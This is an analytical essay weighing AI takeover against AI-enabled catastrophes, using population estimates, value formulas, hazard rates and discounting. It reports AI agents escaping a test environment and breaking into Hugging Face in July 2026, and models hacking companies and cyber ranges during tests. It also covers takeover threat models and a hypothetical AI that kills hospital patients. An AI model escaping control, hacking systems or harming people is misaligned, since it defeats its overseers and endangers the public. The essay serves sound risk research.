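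Thorstad's last correction concerns population. Most large estimates assume that people will fill whatever space they can reach, but birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills us off. Population growth also matters in optimistic models of space travel. In Christian Tarsney's model, where people spread out at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction beats global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill a planet before they move on, as Thorstad assumes, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

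This correction could change the ranking of takeover and catastrophe, because it may apply to them unequally. Thorstad cites work by Alexandrie and Eden suggesting that wars and famines in the coming decades could reduce the number of future people by between a hundredth and a tenth as much as extinction would. Suppose 25 billion people are still to be born, a takeover forfeits 90% of the value of their lives, and a catastrophe kills 820 million people and forfeits 10%. Then

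H(T) = 4.1 billion + 22.5 billion = 26.6 billion

H(C) = 0.8 billion + 2.5 billion = 3.3 billion

If a catastrophe destroys 10% of the future's value, a takeover is eight times as bad. But in the low pair of forecasts, catastrophes are twenty times as likely as takeover, so catastrophes have the higher expected cost. Takeover has the higher expected cost if a catastrophe destroys only 1%.

These projections are fragile over such long periods. A participant in the online discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* argues that low fertility isn't stable, since groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. The participant also notes that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no clear group opposes them. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and that children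 often don't keep their parents' norms. He doesn't include digital minds in his population estimates. Even a 1% chance of a trillion future lives would add 10 billion to the expected number, so anyone who takes that possibility seriously can't rely on the small population estimate alone.

### Futures between the best and the worthless

Thorstad's models contain only survival and extinction. Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi focus more on what happens if we survive. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), they examine what they call Dichotomy, the assumption that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that no action can move the outcome to somewhere in between. If Dichotomy is true, a disaster that leaves humans in power barely reduces the future's value unless it makes the future close to worthless. Bostrom's maxipok rule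 relies on this assumption.

One defence of Dichotomy is that any civilisation decent enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will keep improving, perhaps until it achieves 90%. Very rich people soon run out of selfish things to buy, so even a weak wish to do good could eventually direct most of their wealth. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no natural limit. Someone might want to collect star systems without limit, and people who each want to be the richest can never all be satisfied. Moral desires can be misguided too, and might lead people to build endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded by them.

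Dichotomy would also follow if value had a low upper limit that most surviving civilisations approach. But the limit would have to fall within a narrow range, low enough for most futures to come near it, yet high enough that we are not near it already, or there would be little to gain from survival. And if there is no matching limit on how bad things can get, bad futures will still vary enormously.

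The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that the rest are worth almost nothing by comparison. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, the best use might be to build whatever computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, and a civilisation that built these everywhere would be thousands of times better than one that didn't. Some evidence suggests that experiences can differ this much in intensity. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But our sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work in a similar way. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this claim, which seems right given how little anyone knows about the best possible experiences.

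The paper also raises a broader objection, which is that different groups may divide up the future's resources, and only some of them may use their share well. Even if the best use is a thousand times better than the rest, the future could be worth anything from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on how much each group controls. This is the most persuasive part of the paper, because it requires no view about which use of resources is best. It also implies that a war could do permanent harm without killing everyone or ending democracy. If a war moved a tenth of the eventual resources from people who would use them well to people who would waste them, the loss would be about a tenth of the value of the best possible future.

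### Disasters that leave the world worse

To measure such effects, *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the value of an action in two. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. The subscript x marks the action and b the baseline, in which one simply wastes the time or money. The gain from the action is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

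The first term, the *existential impact*, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second, the *trajectory impact*, is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe occurs.

The paper illustrates the difference with a world in which small terrorist groups can make bioweapons that would kill everyone. The world's governments could remove a 1% risk of extinction this century by forming a strong world government. But this would entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If the surviving future is otherwise worth 1, then P rises from 0.99 to 1 and K falls from 1 to 0.95:

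(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Bostrom's rule implies choosing the world government, even though that makes the future about 4% worse. The choice would break even only if it removed a 5% risk.

A catastrophe without a takeover could also change humanity's long-term trajectory. After a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions, frightened governments might adopt permanent surveillance and emergency rule. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would lower the value of the whole later future by 5%. Its expected loss is 0.5% of that value. A takeover that forfeits 90% of the value has the same expected loss if its probability is about 0.56%. The break-even probability was only 0.0011% under the assumption of a trillion future lives and no lasting damage from the disaster.

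In the low pair of forecasts, this makes the expected cost of catastrophes slightly higher than that of takeover, because catastrophes are 20 times as likely and each takeover is 18 times as bad. But it assumes that every catastrophe does the lasting damage. If only one in ten does, takeover's expected cost is nine times as high. Alternatively, one catastrophe in twenty might lead to a human dictatorship that forfeits as much of the future as a takeover would. The two expected costs would then be equal in the low pair. In the middle pair, where takeover is twice as likely as catastrophe, takeover's expected cost would be about 40 times as high.

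All of this depends on the damage lasting. Most emergency laws and dictatorships in history have ended, and MacAskill and Assadi consider the possibility that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. They think advanced AI makes this less likely, because an AI that enforces a constitution could check its goals against stored backups. Space settlement could also make an early division of power permanent, if the distances between stars make each system easy to defend. A dictator might therefore need to stay in power for only a few decades, until such technology arrives. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of their paper, says the chance that some values, institutions or distributions of power will become permanent in the coming century is at least as high as the chance of extinction.

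That judgement has no model behind it, and it doesn't show how often a disaster would be the cause. A pandemic a few years before powerful AI could do far more lasting political harm than the same pandemic in 1918, but it could also lead countries to cooperate. An estimate of H(C) should average over both possibilities, so a 5% loss after every catastrophe is probably too high.

### How much an AI-controlled future would be worth

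The other side of the ratio is just as uncertain. Let k be the value of a future under AI control, divided by the value it would have had under human control. The share that a takeover forfeits is then 1 − k, so the earlier formula becomes

H(T) = 4.1 billion + (1 − k) × N

Some writers put k close to zero. Thorstad models every existential catastrophe as extinction partly because, he says, on many views little of value would follow the other kinds. The idea that the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest also supports a low k. If AIs filled the galaxy with factories or with minds that feel nothing, they might produce almost none of what matters, even if their civilisation was orderly. Forethought adds that an AI dictator, like a human one, might never come to care about what is good.

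On the impartial view that Greaves describes, conscious AIs could take our place without loss of value if they lived as well as we might have. They might even have better lives than ours, since humans didn't evolve to be happy. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that our capacity for pain exceeds our capacity for joy because an animal can lose everything in a minute but can't gain as much that quickly. AIs, being designed, might not have this imbalance.

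AIs might also share some human values, because they learn from human writing. But as with sparing people's lives, a slight concern for others may count for little in an AI trained to maximise a score. Even a tiny share of the future's resources would be large in absolute terms. A billionth of the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach would be 10 trillion. On the total view, humans would still have lost nearly everything they could have had, though the loss could be small if there is a low limit on how much value the future can hold.

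The table shows how H(T) changes with k, assuming a trillion future lives. The disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 100 million people. In one column it does no lasting harm, and in the other 5% of the future is also lost.

| Value under AIs compared with humans (k) | H(T) | Break-even probability of takeover, no lasting harm | Break-even probability of takeover, 5% of the future lost |
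|---|---|---|---|
| −100% (as bad as the human future would be good) | 2,004 billion | 0.0005% | 0.25% |
| 0% | 1,004 billion | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 504 billion | 0.002% | 1% |
| 90% | 104 billion | 0.01% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 4.1 billion | 0.24% | None, because the disaster always costs more |

Raising k from zero to 50% only halves the harm, so a moderately good AI civilisation isn't enough to justify putting catastrophes first. The result changes much only if AIs would do nearly as well as humans. If they did even half a percent better than humans, H(T) would be negative, and the takeover would be a gain on the total view despite 4.1 billion deaths. Many people would take that as an objection to the total view.

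Since H(T) changes in proportion to k, a reader who is unsure of k can use its average, weighted by probability. For example, a 10% chance that AIs would do as well as humans and a 90% chance that their future would be worthless give k an average of 10%. A small chance of enormous suffering would lower the average, possibly below zero.

The value of k also depends on how well humans would do. If MacAskill and Assadi are right that survival doesn't reliably lead to a near-best future, people might achieve only a tenth of what is possible. If an AI civilisation achieved a twentieth, k would then be 50%.

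## How a catastrophe would change the risk of a later takeover

A pandemic or a war would change the world in which people go on building AI, so it could make a later takeover more likely or less likely. Let Δ be the change that a catastrophe makes in the probability of a later existential catastrophe. That mostly means takeover, but Δ also covers outcomes such as permanent collapse, and for simplicity each of them counts as being as bad as a takeover. The full cost of a catastrophe is then

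H(C) + Δ × H(T)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening, and the risk of takeover is 10% if it doesn't happen. If a catastrophe would raise later takeover risk by 5 percentage points, the overall risk rises by 30% × 5 = 1.5 points, to 11.5%. If it would lower later risk by 5 points, the overall risk falls to 8.5%.

The table applies the formula to a disaster that kills 100 million people. A takeover counts as 4.1 billion deaths if only people alive today matter, and as 904 billion if it also spoils 90% of a future with a trillion lives.

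| Change in later risk | Full cost, only people alive today | Full cost, with a trillion future lives |
|---|---|---|
| +5 points | 305 million | 45.3 billion |
| +1 point | 141 million | 9.1 billion |
| None | 100 million | 100 million |
| −1 point | 59 million | −8.9 billion |
| −5 points | −105 million | −45.1 billion |

A negative cost means that, by this formula, the world is better off for having had the disaster.

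The indirect effect can do more harm than the deaths themselves, even for someone who ignores future generations. But it rarely makes the expected harm from catastrophes greater than that from takeover. With the forecasts above of 30% for catastrophe and 10% for takeover, a catastrophe would have to raise later risk by 33 percentage points before this effect alone matched the direct risk of takeover. In the middle pair of forecasts (2.5% for catastrophe and 5% for takeover), no rise would be large enough. The required rise is modest only in the low pair (2% and 0.1%), where it is 5 points. Someone who thinks takeover is that unlikely would probably have to expect most of the rise to come from something other than takeover, such as a failed recovery or a lasting dictatorship.

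### Cause and coincidence

A world that suffers an AI catastrophe probably has careless developers or weak governments, so a takeover would be more likely there even if the catastrophe had no effect. Δ should include only the change in takeover risk that the catastrophe causes.

Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula that shows why this matters. They write Q for the probability that humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, given a catastrophe. Total existential risk is then

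p(C) × (1 − Q) + the probability of an existential outcome without a catastrophe

In the example with a 5-point rise, existential risk is 15% after a catastrophe and 10% otherwise. The first term is 30% × 15% = 4.5% and the second is 70% × 10% = 7%, for a total risk of 11.5%. Catastrophes add only 1.5 of the 4.5 points, because the other 3 (30% × 10%) would exist without them. Sienicki and Sienicki call the formula an accounting identity, put no numbers into it, and say that a causal claim needs a separate argument.

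They also warn against judging a policy by Q alone. For example, if two of ten equally likely catastrophes would be permanent, a policy that prevents one of those and six of the recoverable ones halves the number of permanent catastrophes but raises Q, the permanent share, from a fifth to a third.

A model entered in a 2023 essay contest on AI risk assumes that human-level AI arrives by 2070, and gives a 5.7% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe through loss of control and 6.0% through other AI disasters. About 36% of the disasters without loss of control would be unrecoverable, which would make them as great a threat to the future as loss of control. These estimates are very rough because they rest largely on the modellers' own guesses about each branch of a scenario tree. The case for a high unrecoverable share also relies partly on the claim that losing 95% of the population would bring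 down civilisation because the easily extracted fossil fuels are gone.

### Whether the survivors would recover

Luisa Rodriguez studied how likely a collapse of civilisation is to cause human extinction within about a generation, and found the risk low even after enormous losses. She thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely if half of all people died but roads, power lines and the climate were unharmed. Survivors could live on stored food for one to ten years, and tens of millions could then farm, hunt and gather. She thinks extinction would still be very unlikely if 90% of people died and a nuclear winter followed, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

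Her main reason is that survivors would be scattered, so a drought or an outbreak that finished one group would miss the others. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.03%

or about one in 3,000. The result depends heavily on the independence and the size of the groups. With 80 groups of 100,000, the same assumption gives 45%, though Rodriguez doubts that so large a group would have a 99% chance of dying out.

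This work makes direct extinction after an AI-enabled pandemic look improbable. It doesn't cover a second disaster, centuries of stagnation or a permanent dystopia, the outcomes that worried Beckstead (2015) in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay for the Open Philanthropy Project. Beckstead accepts, for the sake of argument, that the far future matters more than anything else. He denies that this is a reason to work almost entirely on extinction, because disasters that kill hundreds of millions are much more likely and civilisation might never fully recover from one. If such a disaster were fifty times as likely as extinction, for example, a 2% chance of failed recovery would make the two equal threats to the far future.

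Beckstead gives no figures of this kind but thinks recovery is significantly more likely than not. He is unsure because historians disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened, so nobody knows what would stop progress from continuing. Past disasters are also a poor guide. The Black Death may have killed 17% to 45% of the world's population, but it came before rapid progress began. The world wars and the 1918 influenza came later, but each killed about 5% or less.

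He makes an exception for advanced AI, where extinction might be about as likely as a smaller catastrophe. His essay therefore can't show that AI-caused disasters threaten the future as much as takeover does. It does give a reason to think Δ is above zero. One danger he lists is that a damaged world could leave AI development to less capable and less thoughtful scientists, working under an authoritarian regime in a violent world, which he thinks would make a misaligned superintelligence considerably more likely.

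Some disasters would temporarily reduce takeover risk. If a collapse stopped the production of computer chips, nobody could build more powerful AI until industry recovered. Beckstead considers whether a setback might also give society time to mature before it faces dangerous technology. He is unconvinced, because preparing for a technology decades ahead is hard, whereas the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters whenever it arrives. On this reasoning, a catastrophe is most likely to increase takeover risk if it wrecks political institutions but leaves data centres running.

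### War, weak institutions and repeated shocks

Beckstead fears that a disaster that struck open societies hardest would shift power towards authoritarian states or reverse the long decline in wars between countries. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War, and a similar programme with more advanced technology could be far more destructive.

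Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise coordination. A country can keep its engineers, equipment and knowledge through a crisis and still be unable to use them because communications have failed or nobody trusts official instructions. Safeguards that look separate may also fail together if they depend on the same network. If a pandemic left regulators short of staff and governments unable to agree, an AI system that tried to escape control soon afterwards would face a weaker response.

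The catastrophe in these examples is a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse that it can't recover from. She contrasts this with the usual *decisive* hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fakes have made it hard to believe any document or recording, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Automation has destroyed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has reduced trust in government. None of these problems would end civilisation alone, but economies, governments and armed forces depend on one another, so a failure in one makes the others more fragile.

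If Kasirzadeh is right, a catastrophe's Δ depends on the state of the society it hits. The same cyberattack might add nothing to existential risk in a healthy society and ten percentage points in one that has just been through a pandemic and a financial crash. Events far below the threshold of a million deaths could also matter, and a comparison that starts at that threshold would miss them. However, her scenario is a thought experiment without probabilities, and it assumes a steady decline. Societies also repair themselves between shocks, and her diagram includes local recoveries. Her accumulative path also ends in collapse rather than AI takeover, so it adds to the harm from catastrophes mainly through failed recovery.

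### Turning to AI in an emergency

Governments may respond to a disaster by relying on AI more. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an analysis that favours halting the development of more capable AI, predicts that they would do so after a pandemic. Medicine is one of the main benefits people hope to get from AI, so a new outbreak would be a reason to speed up its development, even if AI had helped cause the outbreak. Dealing with the sick would also keep governments busy but do little to slow the leading AI companies.

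War creates a similar pressure to rely on AI. An estimated 80,000 American military personnel use Maven, a system that combines sensor data with AI to find targets. Sceptical operators reportedly come to accept such systems with use, partly because modern combat requires speed. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%. A country that has lost many soldiers will want more of these robots, and each one gives AI systems more access to force.

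Competition between developers could cancel out a disaster's deterrent effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build human-level AI in which the winner gets nearly everything. In a simplified version, let W be the prize for leading, S the small payoff for following, D the cost of a disaster and q its probability, which is the same whoever leads. The advantage of leading is

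(W − qD) − (S − qD) = W − S

The severity of a disaster, D, cancels out of the model, so a frightening accident that makes everyone think disasters are worse gives no developer a reason to slow down. If each developer also believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, D no longer cancels, and a higher D speeds up the race by making it seem more important to win. In the model, an accident can slow the race only by changing the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for damage or share their winnings.

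### Disasters as warnings

Many people who worry about takeover expect a smaller AI disaster, or *warning shot*, to come first and prompt governments to act. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that AI's uneven abilities make one more likely, because systems may fail visibly before they can do irreversible harm. If a warning shot led to strict rules or a pause, Δ could be negative.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* sets out the conditions for a disaster to have this effect. The disaster must happen early enough and be sudden, shocking and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and respond by turning against further AI development. It also helps if someone has a workable policy ready.

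An engineered pandemic would shock people, but they might never blame AI for it. The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, and a pathogen might show no sign that AI helped to design it. The evidence might be in a company's chat logs, if the company had kept them and was willing to hand them over. A careful attacker could avoid being exposed this way by using a model that no company monitors. Pandemics are among the most plausible ways for AI to kill millions of people without a takeover, so this is a serious problem for the argument that catastrophes would reduce takeover risk.

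People have often drawn narrow lessons from earlier disasters, or none at all. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean indoor air. A 2015 cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States, did less technical damage but caused panic buying and drew in the White House. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* concludes that disruption to daily life gets more attention than technical sophistication. Beckstead adds that the 1918 influenza became an argument for preparing for pandemics but did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.

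AI disasters could have the same limitation. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence competent enough to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt. Any visible disaster would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and governments might respond to that system's failings without doing anything about superintelligence.

In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025), Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines how a disaster could fail to serve as a warning. An AI that runs intensive-care machines decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. The first hospital blames a power cut and another blames faulty software. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have stopped paying attention. Elmore thinks a disaster works as a warning only for people who already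 understand what it would mean. In the comments, one reader cites political scientists who find that shocks briefly make large policy changes possible. Another quotes the writer Gwern, who fears that people treat each near miss as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

A warning can also come too late for governments to act on it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. Because this loss could go unnoticed, the paper recommends acting early to preserve that ability.

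### The Hugging Face intrusion and the response

The best test so far came in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal data and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that they had escaped from a closed test environment in which OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests.

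This was an unusually good warning by the standards of *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*. Nobody could dispute that AI was to blame, because the developer said so. The failure was also relevant to takeover, because the agents had acted outside their developer's control. But it was less shocking than a deadly disaster, since nobody died and daily life went on as before.

Politicians reacted quickly. Two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced a bill on 23 July that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes another bipartisan proposal, which cited the intrusion and would direct a federal agency to write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Ten House members called the recent incidents "warning shots" in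 a letter quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national safety rules, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

Binding action was much slower. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the House left for its election recess a day early. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. A Senate hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Senators were divided over whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*),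 which is the kind of competitive pressure in the race model. The heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with Trump in September, but it was voluntary.

The pressure had not disappeared by December. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than two dozen House members had joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to investigate future incidents. But on 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported still no clear consensus on what a law should contain.

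It is hard to say how much of this the intrusion caused. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reports, two days after OpenAI's admission, but it grew out of a draft they had released on 4 June. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites people familiar with the negotiations who say that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic largely motivated a Senate bill. The intrusion probably made both bills easier to promote. A disaster that killed a million people would surely provoke a stronger reaction, but it could be directed at terrorists or a foreign enemy.

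This record supports at most a small negative Δ after a disaster that people clearly blame on AI, and it gives little reason to expect a negative Δ after a pandemic. It also shows that a warning need not kill anyone. Any reduction in takeover risk from the intrusion came with almost no harm to people, and the more governments learn from near misses, the less they have left to learn from a catastrophe.

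### Whether anyone should welcome a disaster

If Δ is negative and the future is large, the formula can lead to the monstrous conclusion that a catastrophe is worth having. With a trillion future lives at stake, a disaster that killed 100 million people would count as a net benefit if it reduced later existential risk by more than about 0.011 percentage points, or one part in 9,000. If only people alive today count, the reduction would have to exceed 2.4 percentage points, which is much harder to believe but not impossible.

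One reply to the objection is that nobody knows whether Δ is positive or negative. If a 5-point rise and a 5-point fall are equally likely, they cancel, and only the deaths remain. But a slightly higher chance of a fall is enough to outweigh the deaths. A 55% chance of a 5-point fall and a 45% chance of a 5-point rise give an average of −0.5 points, worth 4.5 billion lives in the larger future. A defender of the formula has to say that the evidence for such a small difference is too weak to justify accepting 100 million deaths. That is reasonable, since no one has a method that can tell 55% from 45% here, and Beckstead's overall judgement is that the harmful effects are larger.

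A catastrophe is also a terrible way to get a policy adopted. Beckstead calls it "an extremely high price to pay" for better preparation against later dangers of the same type. Elmore thinks the way to make a warning effective is to persuade people with existing evidence, which is worth doing whether or not a disaster comes. A disaster should therefore be compared with the other ways to get the same laws, and it wouldn't be the best of them even if Δ were large and negative.

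Many people would reject this calculation because they think it is wrong to let millions of people die for the sake of a lesson, however valuable. Elmore says she will never hope for a disaster, because disasters are what she is trying to prevent. Someone with this view can still use the formula to choose between projects by counting any increase in later takeover risk but giving no credit for a decrease that comes about through people's deaths. A funder could then still prioritise preventing takeover over preventing pandemics if the money would do more good there, but could never count pandemic deaths as a reason to do so.

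## How timelines change the comparison

A single probability for the whole period to 2100 doesn't show the order of events. Catastrophes can recur, with one AI-assisted pandemic in 2030 and another in 2045, for example, but a takeover can happen at most once, and no disaster after it can leave humans in power. Takeover also requires more abilities than a catastrophe does, so it may become possible much later.

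### Hazard rates and horizons

The standard way to handle timing is with a *hazard rate*, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an irreversible loss of human control over AI, explains how to turn such rates into a probability. The rates for each period add up to a cumulative hazard, and

probability = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard)

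For example, a rate of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because the event can happen only once. Recurring disasters need no such correction, since their expected number is the rate multiplied by the time.

Let c be the yearly rate of catastrophes, D the deaths in each, u the yearly takeover rate once takeover is possible, t the year in which it becomes possible, and Y the horizon, or number of years that the comparison covers. Then

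expected deaths from catastrophes = c × D × Y

expected deaths from takeover = H(T) × (1 − e^(−u × (Y − t)))

The second line is zero if the horizon ends before year t. The first line is a slight overestimate because it leaves out the chance that a takeover comes first and ends the sequence.

Suppose catastrophes occur at a rate of 2% a year and kill 10 million people each, while takeover, once possible, occurs at a rate of 1% a year and kills an expected 4.1 billion people.

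| Horizon | Catastrophes | Takeover, possible from year 5 | Takeover, possible from year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 million | 200 million | 0 |
| 20 years | 4 million | 571 million | 0 |
| 30 years | 6 million | 907 million | 390 million |

If takeover becomes possible only in year 20, a ministry with a ten-year plan would find that catastrophes account for all the expected deaths. A foundation that looks 30 years ahead would find that takeover accounts for 65 times as many expected deaths as catastrophes do. The two could agree on every fact and forecast and still disagree about which danger is worse, because they chose different horizons.

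Catastrophes lose their lead in this example soon after takeover becomes possible. They cause 200,000 expected deaths a year, while takeover causes about 41 million a year once it is possible, so takeover matches the previous 20 years of expected catastrophe deaths in about five weeks. The middle pair of forecasts (2.5% for catastrophe and 5% for takeover by 2100) gives a similar result. If catastrophe risk is constant, each catastrophe kills 820 million people, and takeover becomes possible in 2050, then catastrophes cause about 7 million expected deaths before 2050. Total expected deaths from takeover exceed those from catastrophes within two years after that and are ten times as high by 2100.

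The fact that catastrophes can recur changes the comparison less than one might expect. Suppose takeover is possible only between years 20 and 30, after which humans are safe from it but catastrophes continue. It would take about 1,950 years of catastrophes to match the 390 million expected deaths from takeover. If each catastrophe killed 820 million people, a rate of 2% a year would cause 492 million expected deaths over 30 years, more than takeover. But that rate implies a 45% chance of at least one such disaster in 30 years, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance at only 2% by 2050.

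### Rates that change

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts from the Institute's 2022 tournament into yearly rates for one recurring danger, genetically engineered pandemics. The implied starting rate is 0.04% a year from the superforecasters' answers and 0.18% from the domain experts'. Both are far below the 2% in the example, which covers every kind of AI-caused catastrophe. In the paper's model, the rate jumps when a "time of perils" begins, at some date after 2030. The later the jump, the larger it must be to fit the forecasts for 2050. An extra cumulative hazard of 4% between 2030 and 2050 means an extra 0.2% a year if the dangerous period starts in 2030, but 0.4% if it starts in 2040. The yearly rate therefore depends on the timeline as well as the forecast of total risk.

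A constant takeover rate is also a simplification. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, from *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard builds up every month, and step hazard comes with each advance. The example treats all takeover risk as state hazard. If most of it is step hazard, slower progress only delays the risk, unless researchers use the extra time to make the advances safer. A ten-year comparison would then make a slowdown look much safer than it is.

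The yearly risk could also rise steadily. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which the hazard of extinction grows in a straight line while AI makes the economy grow exponentially. The cumulative hazard then grows with the square of time, so doubling the horizon quadruples it. In the simplest version, humanity's expected survival time is

√(π / (2 × ε × g))

where g is the growth rate and ε is the strength of the link between consumption and risk. Growth four times as fast halves the survival time. With a hazard like this, a short horizon misses even more of the danger than it does in the constant-rate example.

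### Discounting

Governments usually give less weight to harms that come later, but over a few decades this does little to favour work on the earlier danger. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm 20 years away counts for 55% of its full size, and at 7% it counts for 25%. The table applies several rates to the 30-year comparison in which takeover becomes possible in year 20.

| Discount rate | Catastrophes | Takeover | Takeover divided by catastrophes |
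|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 million | 390 million | 65 |
| 1% | 5.2 million | 304 million | 59 |
| 3% | 4.0 million | 186 million | 47 |
| 7% | 2.5 million | 70 million | 28 |

The two costs would be equal only at a discount rate of about 26% a year, which no government uses. Discounting could still reverse the comparison if the costs were closer. If takeover were 20 times as costly as catastrophes but came 50 years later, a rate just above 6% would make them equal.

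Counting only the years left to people alive today has a similar effect. By Lewis's figures, delaying everyone's death by 25 years cuts the average loss from 32.5 years of life to 7.5, the same reduction as discounting at about 6% a year.

Discounting also affects how much benefit people would require in return for the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls a high rate of time preference a "double-edged sword" when people are not very averse to risk, presumably because it shrinks both the loss from extinction and the gains from growth when these come later. An impatient society would worry less about a takeover in 2060 but also have less reason to hurry towards the wealth that advanced AI might bring by then.

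### Which abilities have arrived

Hacking ability has advanced the most clearly. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones in April 2026. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

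Two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardened cyber range by December. The task was to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, starting with no login credentials and no planted weakness to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It also reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

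The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching or responding. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block at the start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But attackers may soon not have to get around safeguards. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI forecast that models with similar abilities and freely downloadable weights could appear in 2027.

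This ability raises both hazard rates. Criminals could use it against hospitals or power grids, and a misaligned system could use it to escape its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It therefore makes both an early catastrophe and an early takeover more plausible, though holding power over governments and armies would require much more than breaking into one small network.

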